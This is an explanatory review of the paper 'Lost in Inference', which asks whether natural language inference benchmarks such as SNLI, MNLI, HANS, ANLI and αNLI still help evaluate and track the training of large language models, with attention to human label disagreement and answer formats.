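# "Lost in Inference" by Madaan, Hupkes and Coauthors on Natural Language Inference as a Test of Language Models

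## What is natural language inference, and what did the paper test?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In the second half of the 2010s, NLI was a standard test of whether a computer system understands language. After large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, came to dominate the field, papers announcing new models rarely reported NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) asked whether researchers can still learn anything about the new models from the old tests.

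Lovish Madaan, David Esiobu and Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta wrote the paper with Pontus Stenetorp of University College London and Barbara Plank of LMU Munich. It appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and at NAACL, a major computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

### The task

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their paid annotators instructions that included a short example of all three answers. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field."

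- "There are animals outdoors" has to be true if the caption is, so the answer is entailment.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true or might not, so the answer is neutral.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so the answer is contradiction.

Natural language inference is looser than logical inference. Annotators use their knowledge of the world as well as the text, and they have to assume that both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they describe two. Assuming a single event for every pair also causes problems, because a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court would then contradict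 one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues therefore had both sentences describe one photo. This reduced the ambiguity but didn't remove it, and it accounts for some of the disagreement among annotators discussed later.

NLI is a small task, but it can test understanding because entailment and contradiction are part of meaning at every level, from single words to whole texts. Knowing what a sentence means is largely knowing what else must be true if it is. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) adds a practical reason to use NLI. A translation system has to understand its input and also produce fluent output, so when it fails, nobody knows which part failed. An NLI system only picks one of three labels, yet the right label can depend on a quantifier, a tense, a pronoun or an ambiguous word.

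### From standard test to rarity

The early NLI collections from the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges had fewer than a thousand examples each, too few to train a neural network. Bowman and colleagues addressed this with SNLI, the Stanford corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The best published accuracy on SNLI rose from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021, according to the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*. For comparison, a single annotator's label matched the agreed answer 89.0% of the time.

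MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus of Williams and colleagues, followed in 2017 and soon joined GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks that became the usual benchmark for models such as Google's BERT. According to the survey *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020), models improved so quickly that they left little room for improvement on GLUE, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, was needed. By comparison, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) notes that machines took around 15 years to approach human performance on the handwritten digits of MNIST and about seven to surpass it on the photographs of ImageNet.

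All those scores came from models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled NLI pairs. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, users instead put a few solved examples in the prompt and left the model unchanged, a method known as few-shot prompting. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that every smaller version of the model scored almost exactly at chance, about 33%, on ANLI, the adversarial benchmark of Nie and colleagues. On the third and hardest round, the full model scored 34.5% with no examples and 40.2% with fifty, according to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). The GPT-3 paper also noted that the model was weak more generally at tasks that compare two sentences, and concluded that language models were only beginning to make progress on NLI.

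Earlier papers that Hupkes co-wrote added to the impression. In those with Xenia Ohmer, GPT-3.5 scored low on XNLI, a multilingual NLI set. In one with Lucas Weber, the first Llama models scored low on MNLI and the adversarial sets ANLI and HANS. Madaan and colleagues cite these results as part of their reason for the study.

The other part is a claim about neglect. Apart from GPT-3, they write, no paper releasing a large language model includes an NLI benchmark, and GPT-3's own paper reported only one partition of ANLI. Neither statement is right. The GPT-3 paper puts round 3 in its main text and all three rounds in an appendix, and it also reports RTE and CB, two inference sets within SuperGLUE. As for other releases:

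- *GLaM* (2021), on a Google model, reports RTE and all three ANLI rounds, with 40.8% on round 3 from one example.
- *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), on a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, devotes a section to HANS, on the ground that ordinary benchmark scores may overstate what models understand.
- Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) has a row for ANLI, with 52.8% for its smallest model and 58.1% for GPT-3.5.

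The abstract of *Lost in Inference* makes a weaker claim that still holds, which is that developers rarely use NLI tasks to evaluate large language models. The Phi-3 report itself illustrates the decline, since its later table for the Phi-3.5 models covers 21 benchmarks, none of them NLI. The correction does matter to the argument in one way, because published ANLI scores for large models rose slowly between 2020 and 2024, allowing for differences in prompting. There was therefore already some public evidence that the benchmark could be used to distinguish weaker models from stronger ones.

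Researchers never stopped using NLI. MNLI alone received more than 600 citations in 2024. In November 2026, *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) used ANLI round 3 to study how best to use a limited prompt length, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested current models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3, on NLI items.

### The five benchmarks

Madaan and colleagues chose five benchmarks, which differ mostly in how people, or a program, came up with the items.

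**SNLI** starts from captions in a photo collection. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions without seeing the photos and wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one for each of the three answers. For a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label. If at least three of the five people, including the writer, chose the same answer, it became the original label, which the benchmark counts as correct. For 2% of these pairs, no answer was chosen by three people, and evaluations leave those pairs out.

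**MNLI** uses the same method with more varied premises, because captions describe visible scenes and seldom involve belief, time or possibility. Its ten genres include telephone conversations, travel guides, government reports and fiction. *Lost in Inference* counts nine sources, leaving out fiction. The development set has 20,000 items, split into two halves with five genres each. Madaan and colleagues tested on 9,815 items, about the size of one half, so their MNLI scores probably cover five genres rather than ten.

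The sentence pairs in **HANS** are generated from templates. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. In MNLI's training data, this shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. HANS tests three versions of it. "The doctors visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctors" but doesn't imply it. "The senator near the lawyer danced" contains the unbroken string "the lawyer danced" but doesn't imply it either. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains a complete clause, "the artist slept", that may be false. HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI, got fewer than 10% right on most of the item types for which the shortcut gives the wrong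 answer.

For each of these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five HANS templates where it fails and five where it works, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. An appendix to *Lost in Inference* describes the templates as producing items that such shortcuts cannot solve, which is true of only half of them.

**ANLI** consists of examples that people wrote to try to fool a model. A worker received a passage and a target answer, and wrote hypotheses until the model got one wrong or, in the later rounds, until the worker had made ten tries. Other people then checked that the worker's answer was correct. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained stronger models on the new data. Madaan and colleagues use only round 3, in which workers tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is an improved BERT). The passages in that round came from Wikipedia, news, fiction, court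 and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. Only 8.6% of the examples from that round were confirmed model errors. In one example, the passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name, and the hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The hypothesis follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors of this kind. As a result, the round 3 opponents scored 20.4% on the round 3 test set, well below chance, and a low ANLI score partly reflects how the items were selected.

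**αNLI**, or abductive NLI, is a different task with a similar name. Each item gives two observations and two candidate explanations, and the model picks the more likely explanation. For example, Jenny leaves for work with a window open a crack and comes home to a mess. One explanation is that a thief got in through the window, and the other is that her husband came home and closed it. Crowd workers wrote several explanations for each story, and the dataset's creators filtered these automatically to keep a hard pair. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which introduced the task, the best model got 68.9% right and people got 91.4%.

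### One hundred labels per item

Five votes on an item can show that people disagree, but they are too few to measure reliably how much. So for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 existing items and named the resulting dataset ChaosNLI. An item's human label distribution is the share of people who chose each answer, and its majority label is the most popular answer.

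The new labels sometimes overturn the old ones. One caption mentions a woman wearing headphones on a bench. Three of the five original annotators said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the hundred new ones chose "neutral". On other items, the annotators were divided. Half thought that a person gliding under a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and half thought this might or might not be so.

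With items like these, careless answers are hard to tell from honest disagreement, so Nie and colleagues screened the annotators instead of the labels. Candidates first had to correctly answer five easy items on which earlier annotators had nearly all agreed, and about 40% failed for SNLI and MNLI. Those who passed did 10 to 12 practice items. From then on, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check, and anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% had to stop.

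ChaosNLI covers the whole development set of αNLI. From SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues deliberately chose contested items, taking only those on which exactly three of the five original annotators had backed the winning label, about 15% of each set as tested. The new labels for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI had an average entropy of 0.80 (entropy measures spread and is zero when everyone gives the same answer). In a pilot with 100 SNLI items on which the original five annotators had all agreed, the average was 0.31. A score on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI therefore describes how a model handles disputed items and shouldn't be read as a score on SNLI or MNLI in general.

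| Benchmark | Items tested | Possible answers | Items with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,842 | 3 | 1,514 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 3 | 1,599 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 2 | none |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 3 | none |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 2 | 1,532 |

### Models, prompt and scoring

Madaan and colleagues tested six existing models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral. The Mixtral models contain eight parallel sub-networks per layer and use only some of them for each word. The team also trained two Llama-style models from scratch to see how scores changed over the course of training. All eight are base models, which have been trained only to predict text and not tuned to follow instructions or chat. The paper leaves tuned models to future work.

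A base model continues whatever text it gets, so the prompt for an SNLI, MNLI or ANLI item takes the form of an unfinished exam question:

```
Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors.
A. Entailment
B. Neutral
C. Contradiction
Answer:
```

In the few-shot setting, solved questions in the same format come before the question the model must answer. Madaan and colleagues drew these examples at random once and kept them fixed. HANS prompts offer two options, and αNLI prompts offer the two explanations as options.

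The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and its answer is taken from the probabilities of the letters A, B and C rather than from text it writes. In an invented example, it gives A a probability of 0.56, B 0.16 and C 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over everything else. The negative log-likelihood of a letter with probability *p* is −ln *p*, which is 0.58 for A, 1.83 for B and 2.53 for C. The most probable letter has the lowest value, so the model's answer is A, entailment.

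Dividing each of the same three numbers by their sum, 0.80, gives the model distribution: 0.70 for entailment, 0.20 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. One can compare these with the shares of the 100 people who chose each answer.

Scoring by letter takes little compute and leaves no free text to interpret, but it also tests whether the model can connect its judgment with the right letter. A base model that has seen no solved example may get the format wrong even when it handles the sentences well. This makes it hard to interpret the poor scores that all six models get without examples on every benchmark except αNLI. For its open models, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* instead compares the probabilities of the answer words themselves.

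## Do the benchmarks still separate finished models, and is there room to improve?

Madaan and colleagues plotted each of the six finished models' accuracy against the number of solved examples in the prompt. With no examples, all six did badly on every benchmark except αNLI, where it is probably easier to tell what kind of answer is required. Adding one example raised accuracy a lot, examples beyond the third or fourth added little, and accuracy had leveled off by about ten.

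With examples in the prompt, larger models beat smaller ones in both families. Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than the 70B model, which scored higher than the 8B. Meta trained all three on the same amount of text, so data quantity can't explain the gap. On αNLI the scores level off near 85% at 70B. On ANLI the larger models far outperform a fine-tuned BERT, but none scores above 70%.

The benchmarks do separate models, at least when the models differ greatly in size. The Llama models differ by factors of six to fifty, and a test that separates the 8B model from the 405B model may still be useless for choosing between two good models. On the disputed SNLI items in ChaosNLI, for example, Llama 405B scores 64.6% and Mixtral 8x22B scores 64.9%.

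### Scores of more recent models

*Lost in Inference* tested models from 2023 and 2024. The widest recent comparison is in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, which gives these accuracies without examples in the prompt:

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (base) | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B (base) | 89.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 |
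| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 71.8 | 77.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 |

MNLI no longer ranks these models sensibly. The two OLMo models score half a point apart on MNLI but ten points apart on ANLI. Grok 4.7 has the best ANLI score in the table and the second-worst MNLI score, although both results come from only 400 items per task.

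A model can score low on MNLI and still be able to draw the inferences. For the same study, Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis built a set of new items and kept only those on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended answer. On the items with model-written hypotheses, all eight large language models got between 93% and 100% right, including 98.2% for Grok on the items in MNLI's style. Most of these items had only one volunteer's label, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the models can clearly handle easy cases. They probably lose points on MNLI because they don't follow its labelling conventions, or because they favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of MNLI items and Muse Glimmer to 63%, though each answer is correct for only about a third.

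High MNLI scores are hard to interpret too. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from the MNLI items, OLMo 3 32B still got about 73% right, down from 91% (corrected for its bias towards particular answers). It kept 70% of its margin over chance on MNLI, but only 19% on ANLI. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis reached 54.3% on MNLI, compared with 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds, so part of an MNLI score reflects how the annotators wrote their hypotheses.

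The remaining question is whether ANLI still has room for improvement above 70%. The averages in the table include two easier rounds, while Madaan and colleagues used only round 3. *The ROI of Small Examples* reports round 3 scores for six instruction-tuned models in macro-F1, which gives the three answers equal weight and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. The best score is 66.8, from Google's Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples, compared with 60.0 with none. In each of the three families tested, the larger model's best score is 11 to 15 points above the smaller one's, so the benchmark still separates them well.

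We can only estimate the round 3 scores of Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.7. The OLMo models score six or seven points lower on round 3 than on their three-round average, and a similar gap would put Qwen and Grok at roughly 70%. On that estimate, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen does about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model did in 2024, and there are still about 30 points to gain. Neither study tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may well score higher.

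SNLI also still separates small models, though their ranking can change on a similar dataset. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tested six small models from 2024 without giving them examples. SNLI scores ranged from 61.5% for Llama 3.2 to 87.4% for Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. Phi-3 Medium scored 11 points higher than the smaller model in its family on SNLI but 9 points lower on SICK, another three-answer NLI set.

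### Can one judge a base model by correctness?

All six models in *Lost in Inference* are base models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to evaluating such models' reasoning by whether their answers are correct. A base model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation can be wrong. For example, a good textbook may print a wrong answer after the word "Answer:" and then explain the mistake. If a base model continues an exam question with "C", it may be imitating such a page. Treating that letter as the model's judgment assumes that its output was aimed at correctness.

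They back this up with an experiment on 13 base models of up to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1. Half of the 15,200 prompts had a valid form, such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore". Most models usually continued with "Sam made dinner", which follows. In the other half, the second statement was "Sam made dinner", and most models just as readily concluded that Ann had lunch, which doesn't follow. The simple habit of finding the name that has appeared only once and repeating the words after it explains both results, so the correct conclusions aren't evidence of logic.

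The objection does less damage to *Lost in Inference* than it might seem. Chan and colleagues accept that base-model scores are a convenient proxy for tracking a model's development, and comparing sizes and stages of training is most of what Madaan and colleagues do with them. Few-shot prompting helps as well. After several questions that all have correct answers, a correct answer is the plausible continuation. Chan and colleagues doubt that examples are a clean control, since a model may pick up only the format or how often each label occurs. But neither of those tells a model *which* items are contradictions, so they can't produce 80% on a three-way task with roughly balanced labels. (A shortcut in the data could, which is a problem for tuned models too.)

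The objection does apply to wrong answers, because a low score may only mean that a model failed to identify the task. The poor results without examples look a lot like that. But base models can do well without examples. The two OLMo 3 models in the table, both base models, reached 89% on MNLI that way. Their prompt asked an explicit question and offered answer words instead of letters. Their training data may also have helped, since, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining.

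The 70% limit on ANLI also can't be assumed to hold for tuned models without checking. The later scores are in about the same range, but that is a separate finding.

### Forty errors by the largest model

The best models of 2024 scored high on benchmarks including MNLI, and Madaan and colleagues wanted to know how much room MNLI left for improvement. They read 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and judged that every one was open to interpretation to some degree. They print two of these items, each with its hundred ChaosNLI labels.

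In one example, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The original label is contradiction. The model answered "neutral", as did 31 of the hundred people, while the other 69 chose contradiction. There is a case for neutral, since the speaker could think annexation is a great idea even if the Cubans wouldn't like it.

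In the other, the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The original label is neutral, but the model answered "entailment", as did 66 of 100 people, while 32 chose neutral and 2 chose contradiction. The original label is the stricter reading, because there might be a third campaign, though most people assume there isn't.

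The model's answer on the Liddy item matched most people's but not the benchmark's, while its answer on the Cuba item matched neither. Madaan and colleagues conclude from the 40 items that the model's "incorrect" answers are rarely in fact incorrect, which fits the Liddy item much better than the Cuba one.

The strength of this result depends on how the 40 items were chosen, which "Lost in Inference" doesn't report. If they all come from ChaosNLI, as the printed examples do, the selection partly explains the result, because ChaosNLI's MNLI items are the ones on which the original annotators had split three to two. If they are a random sample of all the model's MNLI errors, the result is much stronger, because finding 40 ambiguous items out of 40 would mean that clear-cut mistakes probably make up less than about 7% of its errors.

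The two cases are different populations. The model got 64.0% of the 1,599 disputed items right, so it made about 575 errors there. If its accuracy on the whole set was between 80% and 90%, the range the paper gives for the best models on the easier benchmarks, it made roughly 980 to 1,960 errors in total. Roughly 40% to 70% of its errors would then be on items where at least four of the five original annotators agreed. It would also help to know how the same readers would judge 40 items the model answered correctly. The paper's third printed example is one such item, and people disagree about it more than about Cuba or Liddy. Its premise is "Sorry but that's how it is", and its hypothesis is that things are this way and there are no apologies about it. Only 40 people agreed with the "correct" answer, contradiction.

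### Disagreement and accuracy

Nie and colleagues used entropy to measure how divided people are on an item. If *p* is the share of people who chose an answer, the entropy of the item is the sum of −*p* log *p* over the answers. With logarithms to base 2, a 50/50 split has an entropy of 1, and an even three-way split has 1.58, the highest value possible with three answers. The Cuba item (69 and 31) has an entropy of 0.89, the Liddy item (66, 32 and 2) has 1.03, and the "Sorry" item (48, 40 and 12) has 1.40.

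When Madaan and colleagues grouped the ChaosNLI items by entropy, the 405B model was close to perfect on many of the items with the least disagreement, and its accuracy fell steadily as disagreement rose. This held on all three datasets. The 8B model showed a weaker trend, with similar accuracy in some neighbouring groups. Nie and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020 with fine-tuned models, whose accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

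Some of this fall in accuracy is unavoidable. When 52 people choose one answer and 48 another, the majority label is nearly a coin toss, and even a model that understands the item perfectly can't predict it reliably. A weak model also has less accuracy to lose. Larger models therefore gain most over smaller ones on items where people agree, and a strong model already gets most of those right.

### What happens with the majority labels?

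If the original labels are unreliable on disputed items, one can score the models against the majority labels instead. The majority labels differ from the original ones on 32% of the ChaosNLI items from MNLI, 25% of those from SNLI and 11% of those from αNLI. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first against the original labels and then against the majority labels. The last two rows come from Nie and colleagues. To measure human accuracy, they had a separate group give another 100 labels to each of 200 items per dataset.

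| | MNLI items | SNLI items | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 / 51.0 | 55.3 / 55.5 | 77.6 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 / 67.5 | 60.4 / 58.5 | 86.4 / 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 / 69.7 | 64.6 / 67.3 | 85.5 / 86.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 / 53.2 | 49.5 / 48.2 | 74.4 / 75.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 / 51.5 | 63.1 / 64.3 | 82.4 / 81.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 / 67.0 | 64.9 / 67.8 | 84.1 / 83.7 |
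| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 67.4 / 63.5 | 74.9 / 78.7 | 85.3 / 83.7 |
| People | 66 / 86 | 77.5 / 94 | 88.5 / 97 |

"Lost in Inference" misreports the averages of its six rows. It gives MNLI averages of 50.9 and 55.9, but the rows average 55.9 and 60.0, so the gain is about four points, not more than five. The printed SNLI averages fall by half a point, while the rows' actual averages rise by about as much. The paper also says that only the 405B model gains on all three datasets, and suggests that this model may have homed in on the majority view. The 8B model also gains slightly on all three, which makes that explanation less convincing. Better evidence for it is that the three largest models gain between 5 and 10 points on MNLI, while the others gain no more than about 3.

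On the MNLI items, RoBERTa-large beats Llama 405B on the original labels but loses to it on the majority labels. RoBERTa had been fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI training data, and presumably learned the original annotators' habits along with the task. It also scores slightly higher than people on the original MNLI labels, 67.4% to 66%. On the SNLI items, though, this much smaller model from 2019 beats every Llama and Mistral model by more than ten points on either set of labels. Mistral 7B scores 48.2% on the SNLI items, below the 53.7% it would get by giving the same answer every time.

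### Is there room left?

Madaan and colleagues leave open whether there is room to improve. Models still often miss the majority label, so scores could rise, but Madaan and colleagues doubt that a model should choose that label when people disagree. Nie and colleagues had the same doubt about trying to gain the last few points on these benchmarks.

Ambiguity accounts for fewer of Llama 405B's errors than the reading of the 40 items suggests. On the disputed MNLI items, a second group of people matched the first group's majority label 86% of the time, and the model did so 69.7% of the time. Even if the model missed all of the 14% of items on which the groups differed, more than half of its misses would be on items where the groups agreed. By the same reasoning, the groups agreed on at least four-fifths of the SNLI items it missed. Some of those majorities may be narrow, but they are stable,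 and the model could learn to predict them.

This room to improve doesn't show up when answers are scored against the original labels. By those labels, people get only 66% on the disputed MNLI items, and the 405B model is already within two points of that.

αNLI also has more left than its plateau implies. The paper calls it nearly saturated at about 85%, but people reach 97% on the majority labels, some ten points above the best model.

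On the full MNLI set, however, the new majority labels differ from about 5% of the original labels. A model that always gave the majority answer would therefore score around 95% against the original labels, assuming the labels nobody rechecked are correct. OLMo 3 32B, a base model, already scores about 90% with no examples in its prompt.

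## Can the benchmarks guide training, and where does the paper fit in Meta's evaluation work?

While a model trains, developers save copies of it, called checkpoints, and test each one to see whether the run is going well. They also run ablations, which means training small models that differ in one respect, such as the mix of data, and using the scores to decide how to train a big one. A benchmark that ranks finished models sensibly can still be useless for these purposes if its scores stay flat until late in training or fluctuate a lot between checkpoints.

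Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used the Llama 3 architecture and a custom mix of public web text, code and reasoning data. Each training step covered 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of 2 trillion over 500,000 steps. Each run used 512 GPUs. Testing takes very little compute by comparison. Running one model on all five benchmarks, with every number of solved examples, took about 55 minutes on 16 GPUs.

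### The two runs

With four solved examples in the prompt, the two models' scores soon diverged on most benchmarks. The 70B model began to improve on ANLI and αNLI after about 250 billion tokens, and after 500 billion it was scoring higher than fine-tuned BERT. The 8B model never scored above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI.

Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B does much better on these benchmarks than the 8B model Madaan and colleagues trained, and they conclude that a model of this size improves fairly late in training. That is plausible, but the released model may also have had better data, and the team didn't have the budget to continue its own run to find out. Over that run's 2 trillion tokens, HANS, MNLI and SNLI gave very little information about the model's progress.

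### How steadily do the scores rise?

Madaan and colleagues measure steadiness by monotonicity, which is Kendall's rank correlation between a benchmark's scores and a sequence that always increases. Suppose five successive checkpoints score 40, 42, 41, 45 and 47. The later checkpoint scores higher in nine of the ten possible pairs and lower in one (42, then 41), so the monotonicity is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A benchmark whose score rises at every checkpoint gets 1, and one whose score has no overall trend gets about 0.

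The table gives the values for accuracy and for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct letter. NLL falls as the model assigns that letter more probability. For both measures, a higher value in the table means steadier improvement.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | NLL, 8B | NLL, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| SNLI | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
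| HANS | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| αNLI | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ANLI, round 3 | not given | 0.67 | not given | 0.47 |

If no two checkpoints tie, a monotonicity of *m* means that a fraction (1 + *m*) / 2 of checkpoint pairs are in the right order. For MNLI accuracy, that is about 67% of pairs at 8B and 88% at 70B. For SNLI at 8B, it is 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

In the introduction to *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues write that performance develops steadily, with some fluctuations, so the benchmarks are suitable for monitoring training. Next to the table, they warn that monotonicity is low at 8B and that the benchmarks may not suit closely spaced checkpoints at that scale. The warning is the better guide because the positive summary fits the 70B run but not the 8B run, where only αNLI rises with any regularity. αNLI is also the benchmark on which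 the finished 70B model has already levelled off.

This limits the benchmarks' usefulness for ablations in particular, because people run ablations on small models to save money. The NLI benchmarks give a good signal on the 70B run but a poor one on the 8B run. The 70B run took about nine times as much computation, since the computation needed for training grows roughly with parameters times tokens.

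The NLL columns show steadier improvement at 8B, but some of it could come from learning the format of the answer, with no progress on inference. A model that has learned only that A, B or C must come next, and gives each letter a probability of one third, has an NLL of ln 3, or 1.10, on the correct letter. That is a big improvement on a model that spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, even though accuracy is still at chance.

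Monotonicity also has limitations. It ignores the size of each improvement, so a benchmark whose score rises by only a tenth of a point per checkpoint gets a perfect 1. It also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar scores and a little noise can reverse their order. A low value at 8B may mean that the model hasn't learned the task yet, in which case no NLI benchmark could have shown progress.

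### Ten models that differ only by chance

The measure comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values. They trained each model on 210 billion tokens and tested it at 21 evenly spaced checkpoints. The 13 benchmarks they used included none of the five NLI sets.

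The ten final scores differ only by chance, so their spread shows how large a gain from a new data mix must be to be credible. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, the typical spread (the standard deviation, averaged over training) was 0.2 points. On COPA, which has only 100 items, it was 2.2 points. *Lost in Inference* has no such figures for NLI because it covers only one model of each size.

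To estimate the noise from having a limited number of items, Madaan, Singh and colleagues give the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N), where S is the accuracy and N the number of items. For a model that gets half the items right, this gives about ±1 point on MNLI and SNLI, ±2.5 on αNLI and ±2.8 on ANLI round 3. Comparisons between two checkpoints are usually somewhat less noisy than this, because both answer the same items. ANLI has the most room for improvement but is the least precise of the five benchmarks, so small differences between checkpoints will be hard to see on it.

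Monotonicity varied widely between benchmarks. It was 0.99 for HellaSwag but 0.09 for MMLU, a large set of four-choice exam questions. The average final score on MMLU was 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

The reason was the answer format. In the standard version of MMLU, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model has to give the right letter. Madaan, Singh and colleagues also tried a version without letters, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. On that version, the same ten models averaged 37.5%, and monotonicity rose from 0.09 to 0.95. The models had evidently learned some of the material but couldn't yet answer with a letter.

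With longer training, models score higher on the lettered version than on the text version. In a separate run with a 13B model, the lettered score jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens and overtook the text score. The finished Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% without. The two versions still ranked 70 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, so Madaan, Singh and colleagues recommend the text version for ablations early in training.

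### Could the letters explain the flat curves?

All the prompts in *Lost in Inference* require a letter as the answer, and the 8B model's flat curves on HANS, MNLI and SNLI look a lot like the curve for lettered MMLU. Some of the flatness may come from this format, though Madaan and colleagues didn't test that on NLI. They did little prompt tuning because finished Llama models are usually robust to prompt wording, but an early checkpoint can be far more sensitive to format.

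OLMo 3 7B, a base model of about the same size, reached 89% on MNLI with answer words instead of letters, which gives the idea some support. But OLMo is also much newer, so we can't attribute the whole result to the format.

αNLI is harder to square with this explanation. Its prompts use letters too, yet the 8B model improved on it. By some point in the run, then, the model could connect at least some of its judgments with a letter.

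αNLI doesn't require knowledge of the labels. Each letter in an αNLI prompt stands next to a complete explanation, and the model only has to pick the more plausible one. In an MNLI prompt, the letter B stands next to the word "Neutral", whose special meaning the model must have already learned or must infer from four examples. If the labels were the main obstacle, replacing letters with answer words would help less than it did on MMLU. Someone with the saved 8B checkpoints could test this by rescoring them with both letters and answer words, which would take under an hour on 16 GPUs for each checkpoint.

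### Had the models seen the test items?

All five benchmarks have been public for years, so a model could have been trained on their items and memorized the answers. Madaan and colleagues checked for this contamination using the estimated performance gain (EPG), the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the part judged clean.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a model gets 700 right, a score of 70%. A search of the training data flags 400 items as contaminated, and the model gets 390 of the 600 clean items right, a score of 65%. The EPG is 70 − 65 = 5 points. If the model also scored 70% on the clean items, the EPG would be zero, and contamination would apparently not have raised the score.

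Deciding which items to flag is the difficult part. Madaan and colleagues searched the training data for every run of eight consecutive tokens in an item, and scored the item by the share of its tokens that belong to a matching run. They then varied the threshold for flagging. At the lowest threshold, a single matching run flags an item, and as the threshold rises, more items count as clean. Real contamination should produce a positive EPG that changes smoothly with the threshold.

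Madaan and colleagues found almost no inflation for either model. HANS had hardly any matches, as expected, since its sentences are generated from templates. Large parts of MNLI, SNLI and αNLI had matches, but the EPG stayed near zero. They suspect that the matches are mostly premises, which come from public texts. Training on a photo caption doesn't teach a model whether a crowd worker's hypothesis follows from it.

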